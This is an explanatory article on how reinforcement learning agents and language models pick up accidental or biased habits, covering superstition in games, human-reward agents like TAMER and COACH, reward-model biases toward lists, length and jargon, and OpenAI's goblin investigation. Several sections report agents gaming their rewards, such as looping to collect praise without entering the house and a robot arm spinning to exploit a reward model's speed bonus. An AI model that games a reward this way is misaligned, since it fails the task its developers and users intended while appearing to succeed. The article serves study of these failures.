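However, a program can take a very long time to leave a worse action. The 2023 study simulated 20 actions with very noisy rewards, using natural policy gradient with the average reward subtracted. The best action had an average reward of about 0.97 and the next best about 0.95, and the program started with an 88 percent preference for the second best. It took about 8 million steps to escape that preference. A useless habit that doesn't reduce reward is even harder to remove, because the guarantees only cover leaving an action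 for one that gives more reward.

Mei and colleagues think committing early to one action helps explain why the same reinforcement learning program can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. Many successful algorithms are based on natural policy gradient, including PPO (proximal policy optimization), which is widely used to train game-playing programs and language models. But PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, which the proofs do not cover.

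One remedy is to train several copies and keep the best. If each run had a 22 percent chance of getting stuck, five independent runs would all get stuck only about once in 2,000 attempts. Another is to make the program try every action from time to time, however unlikely it currently is to choose them, and to correct the updates for how this changes the mix of actions. Chung and colleagues proved that with enough of this forced variety, natural policy gradient finds the best action.

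### Two early reports of superstition

The word "superstition" had already appeared in reports on more complicated programs, in which the cause is harder to establish. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained programs to play deceptive games, whose rewards lead players away from the best strategy. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method that learns to predict future reward and uses the prediction as its baseline.

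In one of the games, Invest, a player collects coins and can hand some to a banker, who disappears and later returns with more. The green banker takes 3 points and pays back 5 after 30 ticks of the game's clock. Two other bankers offer larger profits after longer waits. All five trained agents invested only with the green banker, then ran to a corner on the far right of the board and waited. Some always went to the top corner and others to the bottom. When the banker returned, they ran back, invested again and returned to their corner.

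The trip had no effect on the payout, and the agents lost points by making it, since they could have reinvested sooner by waiting beside the banker. Bontrager and colleagues assumed that each agent had once happened to wander to its corner before the money arrived, and had then learned to go there every time. They compared this with Skinner's pigeons. If they were right, the agents' learning wrongly credited the trip for a payout that came from investing.

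They also noticed another explanation, which is at least as plausible. The walk to the corner took about as long as the banker's delay, so an agent could have used its position to tell when a payout was due, making it easier to learn that investing leads to the payout. This would explain why all five agents went to the far side of the board, when accidental reinforcement alone could have led each one to settle on any spot where it happened to be. Chance may have determined only whether an agent went to the top or the bottom.

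The evidence for superstition in Invest is weak. It consists of recordings of five agents, and the researchers did not test changing the delay or moving an agent during its wait. If agents used the walk to time the delay, those trained with a shorter delay should choose a nearer spot.

The second report, *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020), comes from the game company Ubisoft. Iskander and colleagues used PPO to train computer players for a skating game between two teams of three. To encourage teamwork, they rewarded the whole team whenever it passed a checkpoint or scored, and in some versions penalized it when the other team did. If a player happened to be jumping at the far end of the arena when a teammate scored, the training update would make jumping more likely. Iskander and colleagues wrote that this made the players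 susceptible to superstition, and they tried to prevent it by increasing the batch size, the amount of play that each update averages over.

The coin-flip version of the two-action box shows why a larger batch should help. With a step size of 0.5, luck in a single choice moves d up or down by 0.25. If the program averages over 100 choices before each update, the typical movement due to luck falls to a tenth of that, because noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size. A real difference between the actions has the same average effect at either batch size. If A paid off 10 percentage points more often than B, it would gain about 0.025 per update on average, which is a tenth of the noise from a single choice but equal to the noise from a batch of 100.

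With averaging, each update needs 100 times as much play. If the programmer makes the steps 100 times larger to compensate, luck will move the scores about as far over the same amount of play as it did without averaging. A larger batch also can't correct misplaced credit, such as credit for a jump that always comes just before a pass to a scorer. For natural policy gradient, Mei and colleagues note that a batch of fixed size does not rule out permanent commitment to one action, because every choice in a batch may be the same.

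Iskander and colleagues also blocked actions that were impossible at a given moment, and described this as essential to overcoming superstition. An impossible action has no effect on the game, so it can gain credit only by coincidence. Before this change, training was unstable, and training with penalties eventually produced players that did nothing. But the players might have done nothing because they had learned to avoid penalties, so this result doesn't show that they were superstitious.

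Their report shows that experienced developers worried about accidental reinforcement and took steps against it. They did not describe a superstitious habit in any particular player, measure how often accidental reinforcement happened, or compare batch sizes to see whether the larger ones reduced it.

### Later controlled tests

Stronger evidence comes from small problems in which researchers can observe every probability. Much of this work concerns GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, a method for training language models to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. GRPO draws several answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model doesn't change, so GRPO would never develop a preference in the box where both actions always give a reward of 1.

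When some answers are wrong, however, GRPO can make a policy settle on one of several equally rewarded correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested this with a softmax policy that chose from a short list containing three correct answers. Even when the policy began with no preference among the three, it came to concentrate on one, and which one was arbitrary. An answer that happened to appear more often in an early batch received more of the credit, and so appeared more often in the next.

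This clearly demonstrates the feedback loop, although the reward depended on the response, since correct answers earned more than wrong ones. Chance determined which of several correct answers the policy kept, and the others disappeared even though they had never earned less.

Researchers disagree about how much of this narrowing is pure drift. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A a probability of 0.5, correct answer B 0.3, and a wrong answer 0.2. Under plain policy gradient, the average update raises A's score by 0.10 times the step size and B's by 0.06 times the step size. A pulls ahead on average because the policy tries it more often. The difference between the two updates shrinks as the wrong answer disappears. Lochab and colleagues find the same tendency in GRPO, so an early lead tends to grow even without further luck.

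*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) instead models training as a process in which the probabilities of all correct answers grow by the same percentage. In this model, GRPO preserves the ratio between A and B on average, and only chance differences between batches change it. This noise again falls with the square root of the batch size. The two analyses differ in how they translate rewards into changes in probability, and neither fully describes a large language model, in which one update affects many answers at once.

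Either process can begin from an existing preference instead of an accident. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyzed a problem with several equally good actions and one bad one. They proved that, without a restraint, REINFORCE and GRPO end up with a single good action. With a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which many developers add, REINFORCE kept several good actions in the same proportions as at the start. The program's final preferences among them therefore came from its earlier training, not from the rewards.

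A more direct counterpart of the animal experiments uses yoking, as the test of licking in rats did. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model on a two-turn game in which the model answered A or B each turn. Both copies had already learned to answer B and then A. For one copy, that sequence earned a reward 90 percent of the time, and any other sequence earned one only 10 percent of the time. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its own answers. Either copy lost 0.2 for answering B on the first turn. Training used REINFORCE, with the average result of the other seven plays in the batch as the baseline for each play.

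Across eight pairs, the copies whose answers determined the reward gave the trained sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, while the yoked copies gave it in only 634. The yoked copies answered A both times in 2,369 plays, which avoided the penalty. They had started with the trained habit and were rewarded in almost nine plays out of ten, so at first most of their rewards must have followed the trained sequence. These rewards were not enough to maintain the habit, as was also the case for most pigeons whose food became free.

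The baseline helps explain why, because it cancels a reward that arrives after nearly every play. The coincidences therefore left only random drift, while the penalty pushed every copy in the same direction. The experiment can't show whether the habit would have lasted without the penalty. The totals also combine eight yoked copies, so they could hide different habits in individual copies. Schulz designed the test to find out whether control over rewards affects later learning, not to look for superstitious behavior.

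## People who reward a learning agent as it acts

In most of the programs described so far, a formula calculated the reward as soon as the program acted. A person watching an agent and pressing a button for "good" or "bad" needs at least a fifth of a second to react. A fast agent can act again in that time, so its latest action before the press may not be the one the person was judging. Dog trainers have the same problem when they give treats late, but a programmer can build an estimate of the human delay into the learner.

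### Sharing one press among recent actions

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a method in which a person rewards an agent as it acts. The agent learns to predict how the person would respond to each possible action in each situation, then takes the action it predicts the person would reward most.

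When a press arrives, TAMER divides it among recent actions according to how likely each is to be the one the person had in mind. In one task, Knox and Stone assumed that people respond after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. The formula for each action is then:

credit = (seconds of the action that fall between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the press) / 0.4

The task was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build enough momentum to climb out. The car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. Suppose it accelerates right for two steps and left for two, and the person then presses "good" because they liked the move to the right.

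| Step | Action | Time before the press | Credit if the latest step gets everything | Credit under TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.60 to 0.45 s | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 | Right | 0.45 to 0.30 s | 0 | 0.375 |
| 3 | Left | 0.30 to 0.15 s | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Left | 0.15 to 0 s | 1 | 0 |

Under TAMER, accelerating right gets 0.75 of the credit and accelerating left gets 0.25. If both predictions start at zero and the step size is 0.2, the prediction for right rises to 0.15 and that for left to 0.05, so the agent prefers right. Without the correction, it would prefer left, even though the last step began too recently for anyone to have reacted to it.

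The credit for left is misplaced, and repeating the same four steps would keep the ratio at three to one. But this doesn't necessarily affect what the agent does, because it takes only the action with the highest prediction. A wrong guess about the delay is a greater danger. If the person took 0.8 seconds to respond, the action they liked would get no credit, and all of it would be split among later actions. Researchers have assumed different delays, including 0.15 to 0.4 seconds in one later experiment and 0.2 to 0.8 seconds in another.

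Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. On average, their agents reached the top sooner than a standard reinforcement learning program tuned to learn quickly. They also did better for the first five attempts than a version tuned for longer training, which then caught up. Nine other people trained agents to play Tetris, where the agent acted less than once a second and each press could be credited to a single action. By their third game, those agents were clearing about 66 lines. All the Mountain Car agents used the delay correction, and the Tetris agents did not. Because Knox and Stone trained no Mountain Car agents without the correction, their results show that people can train a fast-acting agent this way, but not how much the correction helped.

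TAMER also affects how long a useless habit lasts. In the 2009 version, the agent learned only when the person pressed something, because silence might mean that the person had looked away or was satisfied. A pigeon's ritual eventually fades when the food stops, but a TAMER agent's predictions would stay the same until another press changed them. Knox and Stone relied on trainers to punish unwanted actions, which pushes the agent to try something else, but a trainer may not bother to punish a harmless quirk.

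In a later experiment, the agent treated silence from the trainer as a reward of zero. This should let a useless habit fade, but good behavior could fade too when the trainer stops giving feedback.

### What people mean by a press

Correcting for reaction time assumes that people press for something the agent has already done. In the 2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train a simulated robot to cook, and found that the trainers also used rewards to encourage what they wanted the robot to do next. TAMER would wrongly credit such a press to whatever the robot had just done, and a better estimate of reaction time can't fix that error.

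Trainers also changed how they gave rewards as they came to understand the robot, according to MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*. *Sophie's Kitchen* recommends that an agent show its intentions, for example by looking toward the object it is about to use.

A person's feedback can also depend on what they expect of the agent. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a goal without crossing certain squares. In the first two attempts, some people saw a "bad" dog that walked straight through the forbidden squares, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a detour, and others saw a "good" dog that took the best route. On the third attempt, every dog took the detour.

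People rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). For the first step of the detour, the median rating was 24 if the dog had previously been bad, −23.5 if it had been alright, and −18 if it had been good. People therefore rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people are judging something close to what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

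advantage = value of the action − average value of what the agent currently does

Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of about 6 for a dog that nearly always takes the bad route, and about −4 for one that nearly always takes the best route. These values fit the ratings for the bad and good dogs. But the detour's advantage is zero for a dog that always takes it, and people gave that dog clearly negative ratings. They may have been comparing the dog's behavior with what they wanted as well as with what it usually did.

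COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the person's feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Praise makes the action more probable and criticism makes it less probable, in proportion to the strength of the feedback. This is the policy gradient method with a person's judgment in place of the reward minus a baseline. As the agent masters an action, the action's advantage shrinks toward zero, so a trainer who gradually stops praising it has the same effect as a good baseline.

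MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, each button press did not apply to the robot's six most recent steps, or about 0.2 seconds. Credit for earlier steps faded with age, halving about every 0.45 seconds for ordinary praise or criticism and every four minutes, or just under, for a special strong reward. Because each behavior took less than two minutes to train, a strong reward at the end gave the earliest movements at least two-thirds as much credit as the latest ones.

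The trainer used the strong reward to teach a whole sequence at once. After teaching the robot to follow a ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and then rewarded the entire trip. The robot could then find the cylinder without the ball. Any stray turn on the guided trip would have been rewarded too, but the robot still learned all five behaviors the researchers tried to teach it. The researchers did not measure whether it also picked up useless movements, and the only trainer was one of them.

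The same robot learned only three of the five behaviors with TAMER, and it sometimes lost what it had learned. In a test designed to show why, the trainer first rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it moved forward.

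TAMER caused this because it learns to predict the size of the reward. Suppose the rapid presses had added up to 5 for staying still, and moving forward had earned 3. A single press worth 1 then lowers the prediction for staying still toward 1, and once that prediction falls below 3, the robot prefers to move. By the definition used for animals, this press was not reinforcement, since it made the behavior less frequent. The algorithm failed because it treated the trainer's comment on the robot's behavior as a measurement. Neither misplaced credit nor biased reward explains this, since the credit went to the right action and the trainer was rewarding the right thing.

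Both methods allowed for human delay on this robot, so the comparison does not show what delay correction contributes either.

### Loops that collect praise

If a person praises a dog for every step toward the house and says nothing when it walks away, a dog that wants as much praise as possible can keep stepping back and forth and never go inside.

Whether an agent does this depends on how much it values later rewards. Programmers set this with a discount factor, γ (gamma). A reward one step away counts for γ times its full value, a reward two steps away for γ², and so on. If each step forward earns 1, going into the house also earns 1 and ends the session, and a step back earns nothing, an agent next to the door has two options:

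- Going in is worth 1.
- Stepping back and forth forever is worth γ + γ³ + γ⁵ and so on, which equals γ / (1 − γ²).

Going back and forth is worth 0.67 with γ = 0.5, so the agent goes in, but it is worth 4.7 with γ = 0.9, so the agent stays outside. The agent's choice changes at about γ = 0.62. A trainer can break the loop by punishing each step back, but with γ = 0.9 the punishment has to be at least 71 percent as large as the praise.

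People readily give rewards that an agent could collect repeatedly by going in a loop. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) showed people a garden of nine tiles, with a path along two sides leading to a house. Participants watched 24 virtual dogs make one move each and gave each dog anything from a shock to treats. Of 39 people, 36 gave feedback that would have made at least one loop profitable. On average, even a six-step loop that went up the path, down through the forbidden flowerbeds and back to the start earned more than the largest single reward.

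About two-fifths of the participants tended to reward a dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Fifteen others rewarded moves in the right direction and punished all other moves. Both patterns give a dog useful information, but under both it can also earn rewards by going in circles.

Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train agents that learned from their feedback. Some agents tried to collect as much reward as possible, while others treated each reward as evidence of which action the teacher considered correct. Nearly all kinds of agent learned to stay on the path about equally well, but only those that treated rewards as evidence consistently went into the house, while the others kept walking back and forth to collect more reward.

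In simulations, every kind of agent, including the reward-seeking ones, could learn the task from a teacher that rewarded only entering the house and punished mistakes. But the human teachers did not reduce their praise for correct steps when an agent began exploiting that praise, even though they expected a bonus for training it well. A second experiment, with another 180 people and agents that never made random moves, had much the same result.

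Ho and colleagues concluded that people use rewards mainly to communicate what is correct, not to give a learner something to maximize. The teachers' failure to adapt supports this, but some may have wanted to stop the loop and not realized which rewards were sustaining it.

When people trained a dog that was programmed to improve regardless of their feedback, they gradually gave less praise. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the six-step loop no longer earned a reliably positive total reward. A reward-seeking agent might never reach that point, because it would start looping before it had mastered the task.

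Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, had found the same problem and called it "positive circuits". In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even trainers whose Tetris agents played very badly gave mostly positive reward.

They used predictions of human reward learned from 19 Mountain Car trainers to train new agents with various discount factors. When γ was 1, so that later rewards counted fully, all 19 predictions led to the worst possible performance, and when it was 0.99, 18 did. The agents collected more predicted reward as they got worse at the task, which is what would happen if they had found loops that kept earning reward. However, the trainers had originally taught agents that considered only immediate reward, and might have given different feedback to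 agents that planned ahead.

Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people train agents live in a simple maze, with discount factors from 0 to 1. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between the two extremes was statistically significant (p = 0.0006). About 87 percent of the trainers gave feedback that made some loop yield net positive reward. Trainers of agents with high discount factors punished more, apparently in response to the agents' behavior, but most still failed.

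Knox and Stone largely solved the problem with a small change to the task. When the agent reached the goal, they sent it back to the start to keep collecting rewards instead of ending the session. Agents then did well with every discount factor below 1. If each correct step earns one unit of praise, an agent that goes back and forth earns praise on every other step, while one that repeatedly completes the route earns it on every step, so finishing the task brings the most reward. The change helped less when agents mainly updated their estimates for places near their current position, as many learning algorithms do.

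A loop that collects praise fits the description of biased reward, because the trainer consistently rewards steps toward the house and never meant to reward an agent for walking away first. The loop is not superstitious behavior, because it does produce the reward. It also appears across different trainers and algorithms, which coincidence would not explain. But the reward is biased only for an agent that adds it up over time. An agent that treats each reward as a clue about which action is correct can learn the right route from the same rewards.

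TAMER avoids these loops by ignoring future rewards. It assumes that the person has considered the long-term effects of each action before giving feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) explains that TAMER learns a bad policy when people reward immediate results instead. In Mountain Car, for example, the car may have to back away from its goal to gain momentum. Praising only movement toward the goal would also bias the reward, though without creating a loop, and the car would learn to push uselessly against the hill.

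### From button presses to finished answers

Later versions of TAMER replaced its simple prediction formula with a neural network but kept its approach to timing. In Deep TAMER, described in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), one press applies to several recent actions. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), the feedback comes from people's voices, and the agent divides each reward among its latest actions according to a curve of likely delays.

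The agent in the voice study learned from recordings and did not choose its own actions, so a mistake in assigning credit couldn't make it repeat the wrong action and collect more misplaced credit. Skinner's feedback loop requires a learner whose behavior changes while rewards are still arriving.

Standard RLHF avoids the problem of reaction time in a different way. People compare finished answers, so it doesn't matter whether they take two seconds or two minutes to decide. But a late press helps identify what the person liked, because only a few actions fall within the likely delay. In the Mountain Car example, TAMER could narrow the possibilities to three steps. A person may prefer a 300-word answer because of one sentence in the middle, and the time they took to choose doesn't help identify that sentence.

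## Human preferences, reward models and ChatGPT's goblins

A reward model infers what people liked about the answers they preferred by comparing many pairs of answers. If the preferred answers also tend to share an incidental feature, such as a bulleted list, the reward model may score answers with that feature higher. A language model trained on those scores then gets higher scores by producing lists.

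### Learning a score from choices

The standard method assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the same curve that turned scores into probabilities in the two-action box. A lead of 1 point gives a probability of 73 percent, and a lead of 3 points gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's, by an amount that shrinks as the preferred answer's lead grows.

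Suppose a reward model can detect only whether an answer is accurate and whether it contains a list. In every training pair, the preferred answer is accurate and has a list, and the other answer is inaccurate and has none. Lists are easier to recognize than accuracy, so suppose a list produces a signal of 1 inside the reward model and accuracy produces a signal of 0.5. The list's weight grows twice as fast, and it multiplies a signal twice as large, so the list adds four times as much to the score as accuracy does. When the preferred answers score 3 points higher than the others, 2.4 of those points come from the list and 0.6 from accuracy.

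This reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score in every comparison in its training data. But it also scores an inaccurate answer with a list 1.8 points higher than an accurate answer without one, so the formula predicts that people would choose the inaccurate answer 86 percent of the time.

In a small set of comparisons, preferred answers might contain more lists by chance. If careful writers tend to use lists and the raters care only about accuracy, lists could also get credit that belongs to accuracy. Or the raters may actually prefer lists, in which case the reward model has learned their preference correctly, and the reward is biased only in the sense that the developer never meant to reward lists.

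More comparisons soon rule out luck as the reason a common feature wins. If raters don't care about lists, the chance that the answer with a list wins all of 20 comparisons is about one in a million. But a rare feature, such as a particular word, might distinguish the two answers in only ten comparisons, even in a large dataset. The chance that the answer with the word wins all ten by luck is 1 in 1,024, so among 10,000 such words, about ten would have a perfect record.

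More data of the same kind does not correct misplaced credit. If accuracy and lists always occur together, any division of the 3 points between them fits the choices equally well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that this ambiguity does not depend on the number of comparisons.

### A robot arm that spins

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an early controlled test of this problem. The researchers recorded simulated robots performing a task with varying skill and used a known formula, rather than human raters, to pick the better recording in each pair. They trained a reward model on these choices, then trained a new policy on the model's scores. Because they knew the true reward, they could measure how far the learned reward differed from it.

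In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. The reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons and picked the better recording in 96.6 percent of new pairs. Yet the policy trained on its scores folded the arm and spun it very fast. This policy succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, compared with 83 percent for a policy trained on the true reward. The reward model gave the spinning policy an average score of about 45 and the other policy about 3.

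In the training data, the arm's speed was slightly correlated with the true reward, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed. This bonus made little difference to the score at the speeds in the recordings, but reinforcement learning pushed the speed far beyond that range, until the bonus outweighed everything else. When Tien and colleagues removed speed and other irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input, the arm performed much better.

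The data was also probably less varied than the number of comparisons makes it seem. A set of 324 recordings can form exactly 52,326 pairs, so the reward model may have seen only a few hundred different movements.

Luck is a less likely explanation for the mistake in a second task, in which a robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. In most recordings, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving it toward the back of the head nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, and the policy trained with it moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it. Recordings of a spoon behind the head could have corrected the mistake, but more recordings of the same kind would still have lacked those examples.

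Measuring a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, the usual check, did not reveal these problems. When the researchers added errors to the choices, accuracy stayed high but the policies became much worse. Some reward models with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5 percent.

Spinning did earn the reward that the policy received, so the spinning arm was not superstitious. The mistake was in the reward model, which had given credit to a measurement that only accompanied success, and so biased the reward before the policy began training.

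### What raters like and what they don't

A reward model can learn to favor a feature from very few comparisons. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with a dataset of at most 71,600 comparisons and removed all those that involved lists. A reward model trained on the rest was almost neutral, choosing the version with a list in 51 percent of test pairs that differed only in that respect. The researchers then added comparisons that the version with a list always won. Adding just 0.14 percent, or at most about 100 comparisons, raised the figure to 71.5 percent. Chance would hardly ever produce 100 comparisons this one-sided, but a real preference among raters could easily leave a pattern strong enough for a reward model to learn.

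In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested which preferences are real by having a language model rewrite answers to change one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, vagueness or excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of answers, with three judgments per pair, and four reward models scored the same kind of pairs. The researchers also examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data.

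People seem to like lists. In the training data, when only one of the two answers had a list, raters chose the answer with the list 65.5 percent of the time. People also favored lists in the rewritten pairs, and the reward models' rankings differed from the human majority's in only about 15 percent of those pairs.

Jargon was different. Raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time in the training data, but people liked jargon less when the rest of the answer stayed the same. The reward models' choices differed from people's in more than half of the pairs. This looks like misplaced credit, because an answer full of technical terms may also be better informed, and the reward model assigns some of the credit to the terms. The rewriting may also have made the jargon more noticeable, and so more annoying, than it is in ordinary answers.

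Reward models also overvalued vagueness. Averaged across all five features, the correlation with people's choices was −0.12, while the correlation with one strong reward model's choices was +0.36. *RewardExplainer* (2026) found similar features that a different reward model may overvalue, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

The preference for longer answers is too widespread to be an accident of one sample. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which raters chose the longer answer 56 to 63 percent of the time across several public datasets. Reward models turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. Raters may have chosen some of the longer answers for their extra information rather than their length.

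Wang and colleagues measured the effect with a test that pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. They then estimated how each training comparison affected the results, reweighted the comparisons to reduce the influence of style, and retrained the reward model. The table shows the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the correct answer higher.

| Style of the two answers | Ordinary training | After reweighting |
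|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Correct answer is shorter or plainer | 42.4% | 56.6% |

With ordinary training, the reward model usually chose the wrong answer when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted. The results varied little across five training runs with different random seeds. The same weights also reduced the bias in a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The bias therefore came mainly from the comparisons rather than from luck in a single training run.

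Benchmarks for reward models can contain such shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (2026) found that, in one widely used benchmark, formatted headings helped predict the preferred answer to factual questions, and an instructive opening did the same in mathematics. A reward model could therefore do well on parts of the benchmark by relying on these features rather than on the quality of the answers.

Removing one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. The rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy did not occur without the penalty. They think training shifted toward other features that the reward model scored too highly. They reviewed 30 published bias-removal methods and found none with enough reported evidence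 to rule this out.

### Overused words

Language models are known for overusing certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether human feedback causes this. They compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2: Instruct, which was trained on human preferences, and Base, which was not. Each version continued 9,853 scientific abstracts from the halfway point.

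"Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's continuations and 51.4 times in Instruct's. That is only one or two uses in Base's continuations, so the exact ratio means little, but more than a hundred in Instruct's. "Underscore", as a verb, rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words. Instruct had also received other training, including practice in following instructions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

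Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer text that contains these words. They had Instruct write many versions of the same abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version contained many of the suspect words and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and in 52.4 percent of them the participant chose the version with more of the suspect words.

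If every choice were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 time in 100. But each person judged up to 20 pairs, and the same 30 pairs came up repeatedly. A second analysis allowed for this, but it tested whether the figure differed from zero instead of from 50 percent, which is what indifferent raters would score. Its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of 2.4 points from 50 percent would occur by chance about 13 times in 100. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that raters like these words.

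The results for "nuanced" also don't fit the explanation well. It had the largest increase of any word, yet people chose the version with more suspect words only 46.6 percent of the time when that version included "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off.

Even a preference this slight could have a large effect, however. In theory, training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy ends when it has multiplied the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to:

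e^(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. A 52.4 percent preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 points. With β at 0.1, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an answer with the favored words becomes 2.6 times as likely, relative to an equally good answer without them. With β at 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used, it becomes about 120 times as likely. Real training may produce a much smaller increase, and the reward model may exaggerate the preference or fail to learn it. But a preference too weak to establish with 4,000 choices could still produce a noticeable verbal habit.

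*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) gives a similar explanation for another habit of language models, the dramatic correction of the form "Not X. Y." It says human feedback is probably the decisive cause but acknowledges that this is an inference, because it does not compare models before and after training on that feedback.

If raters favor these words or constructions, the reward is biased and the language model has correctly learned what earns a high score. If they don't, the habit could come from misplaced credit in the reward model or from another stage of training.

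### ChatGPT's goblins

A company can examine its own rewards directly, which outside researchers usually can't do. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began after the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar with them, and a safety researcher had noticed it mentioning goblins and gremlins. Its use of "goblin", typically in metaphors, had risen by 175 percent since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

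The increase did not seem alarming at first, but the habit became more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality setting called "Nerdy". This setting produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that setting. The setting instructed the model to be a playful, wise mentor and to undercut pretension. This explains some of the whimsy, but the published part of the instructions contains nothing about creatures.

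To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs that GPT models had produced for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". The company concluded that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

This is good evidence of a biased reward, though a stricter comparison would use answers that differ only in a single word. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. In that case, the reward itself need not have favored goblins, and the training update would have wrongly credited them. OpenAI could separate these possibilities by replacing each goblin with an equally playful metaphor and scoring the answer again, but its account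 includes neither such a test nor the size of the original difference in scores.

The account also does not explain why the reward favored creatures, or specify whether the Nerdy reward came from human comparisons, from another model following written instructions, or from something else. The source matters because people and models can rate answers differently. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4, unlike human raters, favored answers with emojis and links when used as a rater.

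If the reward came from human comparisons, raters may have enjoyed the goblins, or a few answers that mentioned them may have won for other reasons. The comparisons may not show which. *What's In My Human Feedback?* distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. A dataset with almost no goblins can't show whether raters like them, but a reward model trained on it will still score every answer that mentions one.

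### How the goblins spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as goblins became more common in those responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions. The same network produces both kinds of response, so an update meant for one can easily change the other. Similarly, in the dopamine experiment with mice, movements that resembled the rewarded one also became more frequent at first.

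The goblins come closer to superstitious behavior outside the Nerdy setting, because the account identifies no reward for them there. But the model had learned the habit from a reward that favored it, not from a chance coincidence, and then carried it over to situations where that reward did not apply.

A small amount of training data can produce this kind of spread. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, deliberately taught a language model to mention goblins in its answers. They added goblins to the example answers for 5 percent of the prompts in its fine-tuning data. They also took 5 percent of the prompts in its preference data and created new comparisons in which the preferred answer mentioned goblins and the other did not. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to a standard set of test questions.

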